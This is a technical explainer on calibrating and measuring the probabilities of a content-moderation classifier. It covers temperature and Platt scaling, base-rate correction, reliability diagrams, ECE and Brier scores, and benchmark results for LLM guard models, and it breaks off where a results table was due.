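| Messages | Actually harmful | Stated before | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3% | 11.9% | 6.7% | 3% |
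| 100 | 60% | 88.1% | 93.3% | 60% |

Platt scaling adjusts two numbers, a and b, so it can fit the two groups exactly. The correct logits are −3.48 and 0.41. They are 3.88 apart, compared with 4 for the original logits, so a = 0.97, and their midpoint gives b = −1.54. The original slope was almost right, and nearly all of the error was a shift in level. An exact fit to two groups is no evidence that Platt scaling would also fit a third.

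Temperature scaling makes the second group's calibration worse. Every message in the example has a logit of −2 or +2, so the classifier is always 88.1% confident, in "harmless" for the first group and in "harmful" for the second. It is right about 873 of the 900 messages in the first group and 60 of the 100 in the second, or 93.3% overall. The best T must raise the confidence to 93.3%, which gives T = 0.76. The many easy harmless messages make the classifier look underconfident, so the fit pushes all the probabilities away from 50%, including those in the second group, which were already much too high.

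The log loss does not reveal the problem. It falls from 0.261 to 0.246 per message because the improvement on 900 messages outweighs the deterioration on 100, although Platt scaling would lower it to 0.189. Checking the confidence in the predicted category does not reveal the problem either. The classifier is now 93.3% confident in each of its 1,000 predictions and 93.3% of them are correct, so it perfectly satisfies the weaker definition of calibration that Guo and colleagues use. Matching average confidence to accuracy, as Clarté and colleagues do, gives the same T of 0.76.

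With thresholds of 2% and 90%, the service reviews all 1,000 messages before the correction, at a cost of 2,000. After temperature scaling, it blocks the 100 messages in the second group without review. This saves 200 in review costs, but wrongly blocking the 40 harmless ones costs 800, so the total rises to 2,600. Platt scaling changes none of the decisions and gives a correct forecast of 87 harmful messages, compared with 154 from temperature scaling.

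Temperature scaling can do well on one kind of data and badly on another because it has no offset to correct a systematic bias towards one category. Guo and colleagues found a single temperature surprisingly effective on most of their benchmarks, but in most of their image datasets the categories are about equally common, so there is no reason to expect the network to have such a bias. A service that looks for rare harms has less reason to expect an unbiased classifier, and should also fit the offset b. If it has more than two categories, it can use what Guo and colleagues call vector scaling, which gives each category its own multiplier and offset.

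The offset also matters after a model update. If an update adds 1 to every logit, the service can restore the old probabilities by subtracting a from b, which changes b from −1.54 to −2.51 in the example, whereas changing T could not restore them.

### Development data with extra harmful cases

Adding harmful messages from user reports or earlier investigations to the development data gives a better estimate of the slope, but the operator then has to correct the fitted probabilities for the enriched set's higher base rate:

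logit(p_new) = logit(p) − logit(base rate in the set) + logit(real base rate).

This is the odds correction from the benchmark example, written in log-odds. It works because the odds that a message is harmful equal the base rate, written as odds, times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common messages like this one are among harmful messages than among harmless ones. Subtracting the logit of the set's base rate removes that base rate, and adding the logit of the real base rate replaces it.

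If 10% of the enriched set is harmful and the real base rate is 0.5%, the correction subtracts 3.1 from every logit. A fitted probability of 50% becomes 4.3%, and 90% becomes 29%. A message needs a fitted probability of 99.5% to reach the 90% blocking threshold after the correction. With Platt scaling, the operator can subtract 3.1 from b. With temperature scaling, the operator can subtract 3.1 from the logits after scaling, but this offset is right only if the temperature-scaled probabilities were calibrated on the enriched set.

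The operator still needs the real base rate, and a random sample is good enough to estimate it. If a sample of 10,000 messages contains about 50 harmful ones, the estimate will usually be within 30% of the true rate. If the estimate is twice the true rate, the odds of harm calculated for each message will be about twice what they should be.

The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages in the set each resemble their counterparts in live traffic, and that only the proportions differ. Reported messages may well break this assumption, since users mostly report obvious harm. Suppose 60% of reported harmful messages get a certain high score, but only 20% of live harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones do. If all the harmful messages in the set came from reports, the corrected probability at that score would be 23%, while the true probability is 9%.

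Labels from the review queue cause a different problem, because the service chooses messages for review by their scores. The harmless messages in the queue therefore have higher scores than harmless messages in general. The correction can't fix this, because it only changes the proportions of the two categories. If the operator knows how likely each message was to get a label, it can weight the labeled messages by the inverse of that probability when fitting the map. Messages that had no chance of getting a label are still unrepresented, so operators should also label a small random sample of the messages that the service allows.

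*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how well the correction works when the assumption holds only roughly. The study predicted antibiotic resistance from the records of four US medical centres. It trained and calibrated models on three of the centres, applied them to the fourth, and then corrected the probabilities for the fourth centre's resistance rate. Over 20 combinations of centre and model, the average calibration error fell from 0.044 to 0.033, with improvements in 15. In the five combinations where the resistance rate was at least 3 percentage points away from the training data, the average error fell from 0.061 to 0.037, with improvements in four.

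Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also resampled the data to change the resistance rate while keeping the distribution of scores within each category the same, as the assumption requires. At a resistance rate of 40%, the correction reduced the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. Their test of the four centres used each centre's true resistance rate, which an operator would have to estimate, so the improvements in practice may be smaller. The resistance rates were also far higher than 0.5%. The study therefore supports the correction in general but doesn't show how large the remaining error would be for a messaging service.

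### More flexible curves

If the true log-odds don't follow a straight line, even the best a and b leave errors at some scores. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the messages by score and starts with the observed frequency of harm at each score. Whenever a lower score has a higher frequency than the next one up, it merges the two and gives both their combined frequency.

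Suppose four score levels have 400 messages each, with 2, 12, 8 and 60 harmful ones. The frequencies are 0.5%, 3%, 2% and 15%. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into one step with 20 harmful messages out of 800, giving final probabilities of 0.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 15%. Messages on the same step become tied, even if the classifier had ranked them correctly. A step with no harmful examples gets 0%, which is dangerous when the development data contain only a few dozen harmful messages. If a harmful message later appears on that step, its log loss is infinite.

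Beta calibration is a compromise between the two methods, with three fitted numbers. It takes a stated probability p and calculates

logit(q) = a₁·ln p − a₂·ln(1 − p) + b,

where a₁ and a₂ can't be negative. Near 0% the curve has a slope of about a₁ on the logit scale, and near 100% a slope of about a₂. If the two are equal, the formula is Platt scaling on the logit. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and b = 0, a stated 1% stays at 1% while 99% falls to 91%. Platt scaling can produce those two values as well, but it would then turn 50% into 24%, where beta calibration gives 41%. The extra number is therefore useful when only the high scores are overconfident.

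Fitting a more flexible curve takes more labelled items. Khan and Misri measured how many labelled items per group of questions each method needed to bring the average calibration error below 65% of its original value.

| Method | Labelled items per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning (one fitted probability for each range of scores) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

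Temperature scaling soon stopped improving as the number of items grew. Platt scaling was better from 40 items per group onwards, and at 320 its error was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Isotonic regression had an error of 0.000 on the items it was fitted to but averaged 0.074 on held-out items, so an operator should never judge it on the development data used to fit it.

These counts are much too low for rare harms. Khan and Misri used 1,065 synthetic items, labelled by a language model, and tried to predict whether Laya's answers were right. About 70% were, so twenty items contain about six mistakes. Twenty random messages from the service would usually contain no harmful ones, and finding six would take about 1,200 messages. The number of cases in the rarer category is probably what matters. If so, 50 harmful messages are enough for Platt scaling but very few for isotonic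 regression.

Choosing between the methods also uses up labelled data. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues fitted isotonic and beta curves on development data, but then chose one curve, or neither, by the calibration error on the test data and reported that same error. They acknowledge that this makes their figures too optimistic. A team can avoid this by comparing curves with cross-validation on the development data and using the test data once, to evaluate the chosen one.

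### What no rescaling can do

For a two-way decision, temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope, isotonic regression and beta calibration are all monotone, meaning a higher score never gets a lower probability. Histogram binning may not be monotone, because it gives each range of scores its own observed frequency. If the classifier scores harmless news reports about violence higher than real threats, a monotone method can at most give both the same probability. It can't reverse their order.

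Rescaling does not change grouping loss, because any map from scores to probabilities gives messages with the same score the same probability. Suppose 100 messages read "I'm going to kill you tonight", and 90 are between friends playing a video game while 10 are threats to former partners. A classifier that reads only the text gives all 100 the same score, and the best possible map assigns each a probability of 10%. To block only the 10 threats, the service needs more information, such as who the recipient is.

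An operator can bring in some new information by fitting a separate map to each group of cases. Laya's confidence, for example, was 22 percentage points too high on questions with eleven or more options and 5 points too low on multiple-choice questions with three to five. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions, they got 2.43, a compromise between the 4.20 needed for the first group and the 0.75 needed for the second. This raised the calibration error over all the questions from 0.073 to 0.173, whereas fitting a separate temperature to each group lowered it to 0.039.

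Even that left differences within the groups. Among the questions with three to five options, Laya's original confidence was 22 points too low on Japanese text and 15 points too high on Arabic, so the two languages needed corrections in opposite directions. Splitting the data further would help if there were enough labels. But if the messaging service fitted separate maps for five equally common languages, each map would have only about ten of the 50 harmful messages in the random sample.

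## Measuring calibration: reliability diagrams, calibration error and proper scores

Most checks of a calibration map on the test data group cases with similar predicted probabilities and compare each group's average probability with how often the event occurred, as the rain table from 1920 did.

### A reliability diagram by hand

Suppose the messaging service also runs its classifier on user-reported messages, which are much more often harmful, and has labels for 1,000 of them. The operator divides the scale into ten equal ranges, called bins. No message scores between 40% and 80%, so only six bins contain messages.

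| Bin | Messages | Average stated probability | Expected harmful | Actually harmful | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 500 | 4% | 20 | 10 | 2% |
| 10–20% | 200 | 14% | 28 | 40 | 20% |
| 20–30% | 100 | 25% | 25 | 35 | 35% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 35% | 21 | 12 | 20% |
| 80–90% | 60 | 85% | 51 | 42 | 70% |
| 90–100% | 80 | 95% | 76 | 72 | 90% |

A reliability diagram has one point for each bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points at 14% and 25% are above the diagonal because those stated probabilities are too low, and the other four points are below it.

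Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at its bin's average probability, because the middle of the bin can mislead if the scores are bunched at one end. Error bars help show which gaps could be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point gap in the 30–40% bin, where the standard error is about 5 points, but it could well explain the 5-point gap in the top bin, where the standard error is about 3. The diagram also needs a histogram of the scores next to it because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the points don't show how many cases are in each bin.

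The ECE reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |observed frequency − average stated probability|,

where n_b is the number of messages in bin b and N is the total. Multiplying a bin's gap by its number of messages gives the difference between the expected and actual numbers of harmful messages. The ECE is therefore (10 + 12 + 10 + 9 + 9 + 4)/1,000 = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 15 points. It suits applications where one bad range of scores could do serious damage, but a bin with only a handful of messages can determine the result.

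Now suppose the operator uses five bins instead of ten, with the same messages, labels and probabilities.

| Bin | Messages | Expected harmful | Actually harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 700 | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| 20–40% | 160 | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| 80–100% | 140 | 127 | 114 | 13 |

Merging the bins lowers the ECE to 0.016, less than a third of what it was. Probabilities below 10% were too high and those between 10% and 20% were too low, so the two errors almost cancel in the merged bin. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that because errors can cancel, it is hard to tell whether a lower ECE comes from better calibration or just more cancellation. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists sensitivity to the bins among the most common complaints about ECE.

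Nixon and colleagues recommend choosing bin boundaries so that every bin contains the same number of predictions. Neural networks tend to give very confident answers, so one or two equal-width bins usually determine most of the ECE. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the rankings of recalibration methods were more consistent with equally filled bins.

### Two biases in opposite directions

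Using more bins reduces how much overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out within each bin. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. When they recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling and tested it on 25,000 images, the measured error was around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that published calibration errors for Platt scaling and temperature scaling are too low.

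With limited data, however, more bins raise the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has gaps in its diagram, because the number of harmful messages in a bin varies by chance. ECE is calculated from the absolute size of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. If the probabilities in the ten-bin example were all correct, the ECE would average about 0.018 on 1,000 messages. On 100 messages it would average about 0.056, which is higher than the badly calibrated classifier's ECE on 1,000 messages.

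An operator can find this baseline for any test set by simulation. They keep the stated probabilities, draw random labels as if those probabilities were correct, calculate the ECE, and repeat this many times. In the example, the simulated ECE would rarely exceed 0.03, so an ECE of 0.054 is good evidence of miscalibration.

Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, is to subtract from each squared gap the part that chance would explain. For a bin with n_b messages and observed frequency ȳ, this part is ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n_b − 1). In the ten-bin example, the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.069 to 0.063. With a tenth of the data and the same frequencies, the correction would be larger than the estimate, so the data could not show any miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that with this correction the number of labels needed grows with the square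 root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself.

The two biases can reverse a conclusion. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared image classifiers after temperature scaling in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found that ECE and the error rate were almost linearly related. But whether the more accurate classifiers appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. The upward bias is smaller for accurate classifiers, partly because a frequency near 100% varies less by chance than one near 50%. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases, and comparing ECEs from different papers is risky.

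### Scores that never repeat

If the classifier can return any number between 0 and 1, a reliability diagram can fail to show large calibration errors. Suppose all its scores are between 49% and 51%, and a message is harmful exactly when the sixth decimal digit of its score is odd. About half of the messages in every bin are harmful, so the diagram looks perfect. But at each exact score, either all messages are harmful or none are, so the true ECE is about 0.5.

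No method can rule out such cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a theorem that, for any estimator of squared ECE and any number of labels, there is a population on which the average estimate is far from the true value. For scores around 50%, the error is at least 0.125, which is the squared ECE of a classifier whose probabilities are all off by about 35 percentage points.

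Every estimate of calibration error for continuous scores assumes that messages with similar scores are harmful at similar rates. This is reasonable in practice, because nobody expects a difference in the sixth decimal place to determine whether a message is harmful. Kumar and colleagues avoid the assumption by fitting a Platt curve and then replacing each probability with the average for its bin. The classifier then returns only a limited number of values, and the operator can count outcomes at each one.

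ECE can also jump when the probabilities hardly change. Suppose half the messages are harmful and the classifier gives every message 50%, so the ECE is 0. A new version gives the harmful messages 50.1% and the others 49.9%. The ranking is now perfect, but the ECE is 0.499, even though no decision would change at thresholds of 2% and 90%. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that such jumps are possible. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes an alternative called U-calibration error, which measures the most that anyone could lose, across all decision problems with limited payoffs, by trusting the predictions instead of always taking the best single action.

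### What newer estimators repair

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) removes both the bins and the jumps. Its method estimates the frequency at a given score as a weighted average of all the labels, with the largest weights for messages whose scores are closest. It chooses the amount of smoothing automatically, so operators have no setting to adjust. In the paper's example, the ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smooth version is 0.138 ± 0.016. The accompanying free software, relplot, draws the curve with an uncertainty band. Smooth ECE is a different quantity from ECE, though, because smoothing remains part of its definition even with unlimited data.

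The smooth diagram doesn't show how well the probabilities separate harmful cases from harmless ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made it much harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression.

Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, is easy to calculate. The operator sorts the messages by score, subtracts the stated probability p from each label y, multiplies each difference by the next one and averages the products:

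rankECE = (1/n) · Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1}).

If the classifier states 10% for a group of messages, the product of two neighbours' errors is 0.81 when both are harmful, −0.09 when only one is, and 0.01 when neither is. These products average 0 if 10% of the messages are harmful, and 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap, if 30% are. Chance errors in neighbouring labels are independent, so they cancel out. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error.

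*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration error as the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. The method fits a flexible calibration map on part of the test data, measures how much the map reduces the loss on the rest, then switches the parts. An imperfect map removes too little loss, so this estimate is also too low on average. In tests on data with known calibration errors, the method was among the most accurate of 17 for two-category classification. It can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

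Both rankECE and V-ECE tend to underestimate calibration error, so a result well above 0 is good evidence of miscalibration, but a result near 0 is weaker evidence that the classifier is calibrated.

### Log loss and the Brier score

The calibration maps in the last section minimise log loss, and an operator can also use log loss on the test data as a measure. The Brier score, an alternative from weather forecasting, is the average of (p − y)², where the label y is again 1 or 0.

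Both are proper scores, which means predicting the true probability gives the best expected score. If 10% of a group of messages are harmful, predicting 10% for all of them gives an average Brier score of 0.090, where lower is better. Predicting 5% gives 0.0925, and predicting 20% gives 0.100.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate. It measures how well the classifier separates risky messages from safe ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the data.

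In the ten-bin example, 21.1% of the messages are harmful. If each message has its bin's average probability, the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.073 + 0.166 = 0.099. Perfect recalibration would remove only the 0.005, about a twentieth of the total.

A better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because resolution is usually the larger part of the score. Suppose 20% of messages are harmful and the old classifier gives every message 20%. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.160. A new classifier gives the harmful messages 70% and the harmless ones 10%. The Brier score improves to 0.026 and log loss falls from 0.50 to 0.16, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.14. With thresholds of 2% and 90%, the service would still review every message, so it would gain nothing from the new classifier until it recalibrated the scores.

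The same thing happens with real classifiers. Minderer and colleagues found that log loss and the Brier score both closely followed the error rate across 180 image models. They had to remove the effect of accuracy statistically before they could see differences in calibration.

If two calibration maps for the same classifier both keep its ranking, any difference in expected log loss comes from calibration, so the objection doesn't apply. But the improvement may be at scores that don't matter for the decision, as with temperature scaling on the 900 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring messages.

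For rare harms, log loss and the Brier score can differ in how heavily they penalize serious mistakes. If a classifier gives a harmful message a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, the message's Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, but its log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Raw Brier scores also look excellent when harm is rare. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message a probability of 0.5% scores about 0.005. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, the percentage improvement over such a constant forecast.

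### Slope and intercept

Another check is to fit the same regression as Platt scaling to the test labels, with the logit of each stated probability p as the score:

P(Y = 1) = σ(a · logit(p) + b).

Here the operator uses the two fitted numbers, the slope a and the intercept b, to check the probabilities rather than correct them. If the probabilities are calibrated, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, so the classifier is overconfident, and a slope above 1 means it is underconfident. If the slope is 1, the intercept measures the overall shift in the probabilities and is negative when they are too high. The operator has to use fresh labels, because Platt-scaled probabilities always have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data used to fit the scaling, unless that fit softened the labels.

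*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) credits the method to the statistician David Cox in 1958 and applies it to a decision model that answers yes-or-no questions about police crash reports. The fitted slope was 1.63 and the intercept −0.82, so a stated 10% means about 1%, a stated 50% means 31% and a stated 95% means 98%. The model was therefore underconfident, and its probabilities were also too high on average (4.8%, against a true rate of 2.7%). The ECE of 0.023 shows that there was an error but not what kind.

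The intercept and slope have to be read together. The intercept is the correction at a stated probability of 50%, where the logit is 0, but for rare harms few cases fall near 50%. If the slope is far from 1, the correction at 1% or 2% may be very different. An operator who wants only the overall level shift can fix the slope at 1 and fit the intercept alone.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use the same two-number correction for a formal test. They applied it to a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in 10,000 images. The slope was 0.17, so low that a stated 99% meant about 66%. The test compares the total log loss before and after the correction. If the probabilities are calibrated, twice the reduction in loss exceeds 6 only about 5% of the time. For Platt scaling on the 900 and 100 messages in the earlier example,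 twice the reduction is 144. As Lane notes, though, nearly every real classifier fails such a test given enough data, so the size of the error matters more than whether the test detects one.

A slope and an intercept describe a straight line, so they miss errors that alternate between too high and too low. In the ten-bin example, the slope is 0.87 and the intercept is −0.27, which suggests mild overconfidence. But the fitted curve gives about 14% for the messages in the 10–20% bin, where 20% are harmful. The 1,000 messages include 211 harmful ones, enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.11. With 50 harmful messages and the same spread of scores, the margin would be about 0.22.

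### Rare harms and the band around a threshold

In the service's ordinary traffic, nearly all messages score close to 0%. Suppose that one day 99,600 of the 100,000 messages get a stated probability of 0.2%, which is correct. The other 400 get 92%, but only 75% of them are harmful. The ECE is 0.004 × 0.17 = 0.0007, which looks excellent. But the service blocks all 400 messages, including 100 harmless ones. At the costs used earlier, these wrong blocks cost 2,000 that day, while reviewing the 400 messages would have cost 800.

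Filling bins equally, as is usually advised, makes the problem harder to see here. With ten bins of 10,000 messages each, all 400 high-scoring messages fall into the last bin along with 9,600 others, and the diagram shows a point with a stated probability of 3.9% and an observed frequency of 3.2%. Rafe and Das had a related problem with rare events in crash reports. Nearly all the reports had one of two or three probabilities, so a ten-bin diagram had only a few usable points. Their model also rounded its probabilities to two decimals, which sets a minimum calibration error for events rarer than 1%.

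The service can instead take a narrow band around each threshold, label a random sample of the messages in it, and compare the observed frequency with the average stated probability. The band must cover both sides of the threshold, so the sample at the review threshold includes some messages that the service allows.

The number of labels depends on the precision required. To estimate a frequency p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

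n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/d²

labels. Estimating a frequency of 10% to within 3 points takes 384 labelled messages in the band, of which about 38 will be harmful. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many. For a review threshold of 2%, a margin of 3 points would be useless, and a margin of 1 point takes about 750 labels.

The operator should select these messages by score. If one message in 1,000 falls in the band, a random sample of all traffic would need 384,000 messages to include 384 from the band. Rafe and Das chose their crash reports so that every part of the scale had some labels, including the sparsely populated middle. To estimate averages for all reports, they then had to give the labels very unequal weights, which made the estimates less precise. Their 2,416 usable judgments gave about as much precision as 1,265 from a simple random sample. An operator who checks only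 one band, and samples evenly within it, can weight the labels equally and avoid this loss of precision.

A stated probability can match the overall frequency in a band but be wrong for groups within it. Suppose the service blocks 1,000 messages with a stated probability of 92%, and 92% of them are harmful. If 800 are in English and 96% of those are harmful, only 76% of the other 200 are. Then 24% of the blocks on people writing in other languages are wrong, compared with 4% for people writing in English. At a 76% probability of harm, the service should send messages to a reviewer instead of blocking them. Laya's opposite errors on Japanese and Arabic text suggest that differences of this size are realistic.

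Nixon and colleagues found a similar effect across ImageNet's image categories. Histogram binning reduced a network's ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they calculated the error separately for each category and averaged the results, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

Lane describes the grouping diagram, a version of the reliability diagram that shows two groups of cases in each bin, chosen to make the difference between them as large as possible. It can reveal groups that nobody thought to check, but it requires information about the messages beyond their scores.

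A service with two thresholds and ten languages has 20 bands to check, which takes 7,680 labels at 384 per band. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one of the 20 checks will look wrong by chance, so the operator should collect new labels for a suspicious band before changing its calibration map. A service that can't collect this many labels will probably do best to start with the threshold where mistakes are most harmful and the languages with the most traffic.

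| Diagnostic | What it detects | What it misses | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Which scores are too high or too low | Errors that cancel within a bin | 384 in a bin near 10%, for a margin of 3 points |
| ECE | The average size of the gaps | Large errors that affect few cases | In the ten-bin example, chance alone gives 0.018 with 1,000 labels and 0.056 with 100 |
| Smooth ECE, rankECE, V-ECE | Overall miscalibration, without a choice of bins | Large errors that affect few cases; abrupt changes between similar scores | No fixed number; resampling the data shows the uncertainty |
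| Log loss and Brier score | Changes in ranking and calibration combined | Which of the two has changed | No fixed number; for rare harms, the number of harmful cases matters most |
| Slope and intercept | General overconfidence or underconfidence, and level shifts | Errors that go back and forth along the scale | About 50 harmful cases for a margin of 0.2 in the slope, if scores are well spread |
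| Band around a threshold | Errors that change decisions | Errors elsewhere on the scale, and errors that cancel between groups | 384 for 10% ± 3 points; about 750 for 2% ± 1 point |
| Band checks by language or user group | Errors that cancel between groups | Differences within each group | The same number again for every group |

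## Benchmark experiments on what rescaling repairs

In most published tests of temperature scaling, researchers take a trained classifier, fit T on some labelled examples, and compare the ECE on other examples before and after the correction. The method does well when both sets of examples come from the same source, and much less well when they don't.

### Neural networks from 2005 to 2021

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities in two-way classification, which left little reason to apply Platt scaling to them. By 2017 newer networks were less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues trained an old and a new design on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while the new 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%. Networks tended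 to be worse calibrated when they were deeper, wider or trained with less weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have found the cause.

A single temperature, fitted on 5,000 images, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet (1,000 categories) fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. A news article classifier's ECE went from 0.85% to 0.91%, because there was hardly any error to remove. More flexible corrections did no better on the images. Vector scaling gave nearly the same multiplier to every category, which amounts to a single temperature. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, has to fit about 10,000 numbers for 100 categories, and it raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

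Some later networks broke the trend towards overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues compared 16 families of image models and found that two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated before any correction. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated but more accurate. The amount of training data made no consistent difference. In one design, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at 1.85%. An operator therefore can't tell from a network's age or size whether it needs correcting.

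Minderer and colleagues also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a system can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the system declined more than about 70% of the images. A small advantage in calibration is a poor reason to choose a model that is so much less accurate.

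### Nine guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label a user's request, or another model's response, as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. The nine included three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers applied softmax to the logits of the two labels and measured the ECE of each guard's confidence in the label it chose.

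On ordinary requests, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Their main finding is that guards tend to be overconfident, but the reliability diagrams in their appendix support this for only six of the nine, with the two Aegis models and MD-Judge as the exceptions.

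The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another. Some of the variation comes from the makeup of the benchmarks, since two of the seven sets contain only harmful requests. A guard that gives every request in such a set a 70% probability of harm labels them all correctly, but its ECE is 30%. On these two sets, a guard could look badly calibrated even if its probabilities were right for live traffic.

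Liu and colleagues also tested six of the guards on adversarial requests, which are altered to get past a model's safeguards. The ECEs ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%, and each guard's ECE was higher than its average on ordinary requests. The fairest comparison is with unaltered harmful requests from the same benchmark, although they are not the same requests. The third Llama Guard's ECE was 8.8% on the unaltered requests and 46.2% on the adversarial ones, and WildGuard's was 6.3% and 34.9%. The first Llama Guard's ECE was about the same on both, because it was already 68.1% on the unaltered requests, and both Aegis models had somewhat lower ECEs on the adversarial requests. The guards were better calibrated when they judged the responses to the adversarial requests, with ECEs from 12.1% to 30.8%.

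WildGuard's result on adversarial requests is odd because its ECE was 34.9 points despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a score that high means at most about 13% of WildGuard's decisions were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so if both figures describe the same decisions, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from confidence that was too low. A temperature above 1 would lower that confidence further and increase this part of the ECE.

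A guard's calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from one model and 49.4% on responses from another. These groups contain only 69 and 45 responses, so chance inflates both figures, but not by enough to explain the 39-point gap.

### A temperature borrowed from another benchmark

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the guards' calibration with temperature scaling. They had no development data for most of the benchmarks, so they fitted each guard's temperature on one of them, XSTest, and used that temperature on all of them. XSTest has 450 requests, and its safe ones resemble unsafe ones in wording or topic.

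For the first Llama Guard, the ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but this result is optimistic because the temperature was fitted on the same requests. On requests from a different benchmark, WildGuardMix, the ECE fell only from 28.6% to 26.0%. Across the six guards and the six other sets of requests, temperatures fitted on XSTest reduced the ECE in 21 of the 36 combinations, never by more than 6 percentage points, and increased it in the other 15.

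The results on responses were slightly better. The average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points. The ninth, MD-Judge, had not been overconfident before scaling, and its calibration got worse on all four sets. After scaling, every guard's average ECE was still above 14%.

Two other methods need no labelled data. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and treats any preference for one label as bias. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to the harm logit of every request. This level shift raises a 5% probability of harm to 91%. Liu and colleagues report that contextual calibration worked best for requests, because it lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards. But two of the seven sets contain only unsafe requests, and a shift towards "unsafe" is bound to look good on them. Averaged over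 the other five sets, the ECE fell for only two of the six guards, and WildGuard's rose from 18% to 34%.

Batch calibration divides each label's probability by that label's average over a batch of unlabelled cases. It would be a serious mistake in the messaging service, where the average probability of harm should be 0.5%. Correcting this low average as if it were bias would multiply the odds of harm by 199, so a message with a correct probability of 0.5% would get 50%.

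Liu and colleagues conclude that no single method fully corrects the guard models' calibration. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, they add that development data from the same source as the test data gives a better temperature.

### One temperature per model, fitted on similar data

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested temperature scaling under more favourable conditions. The benchmark combines about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, and roughly half of the items are harmful. Six general-purpose language models chose either option A, to flag an item, or option B, to leave it alone. Their average confidence was 94%, and their average accuracy was 74%.

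Hu randomly split the pooled items in half, fitted one temperature per model on the first half and measured the ECE on the second, then repeated this with 20 different splits. The last two columns show each model's error rate on all items and on the 50% of items it was most confident about.

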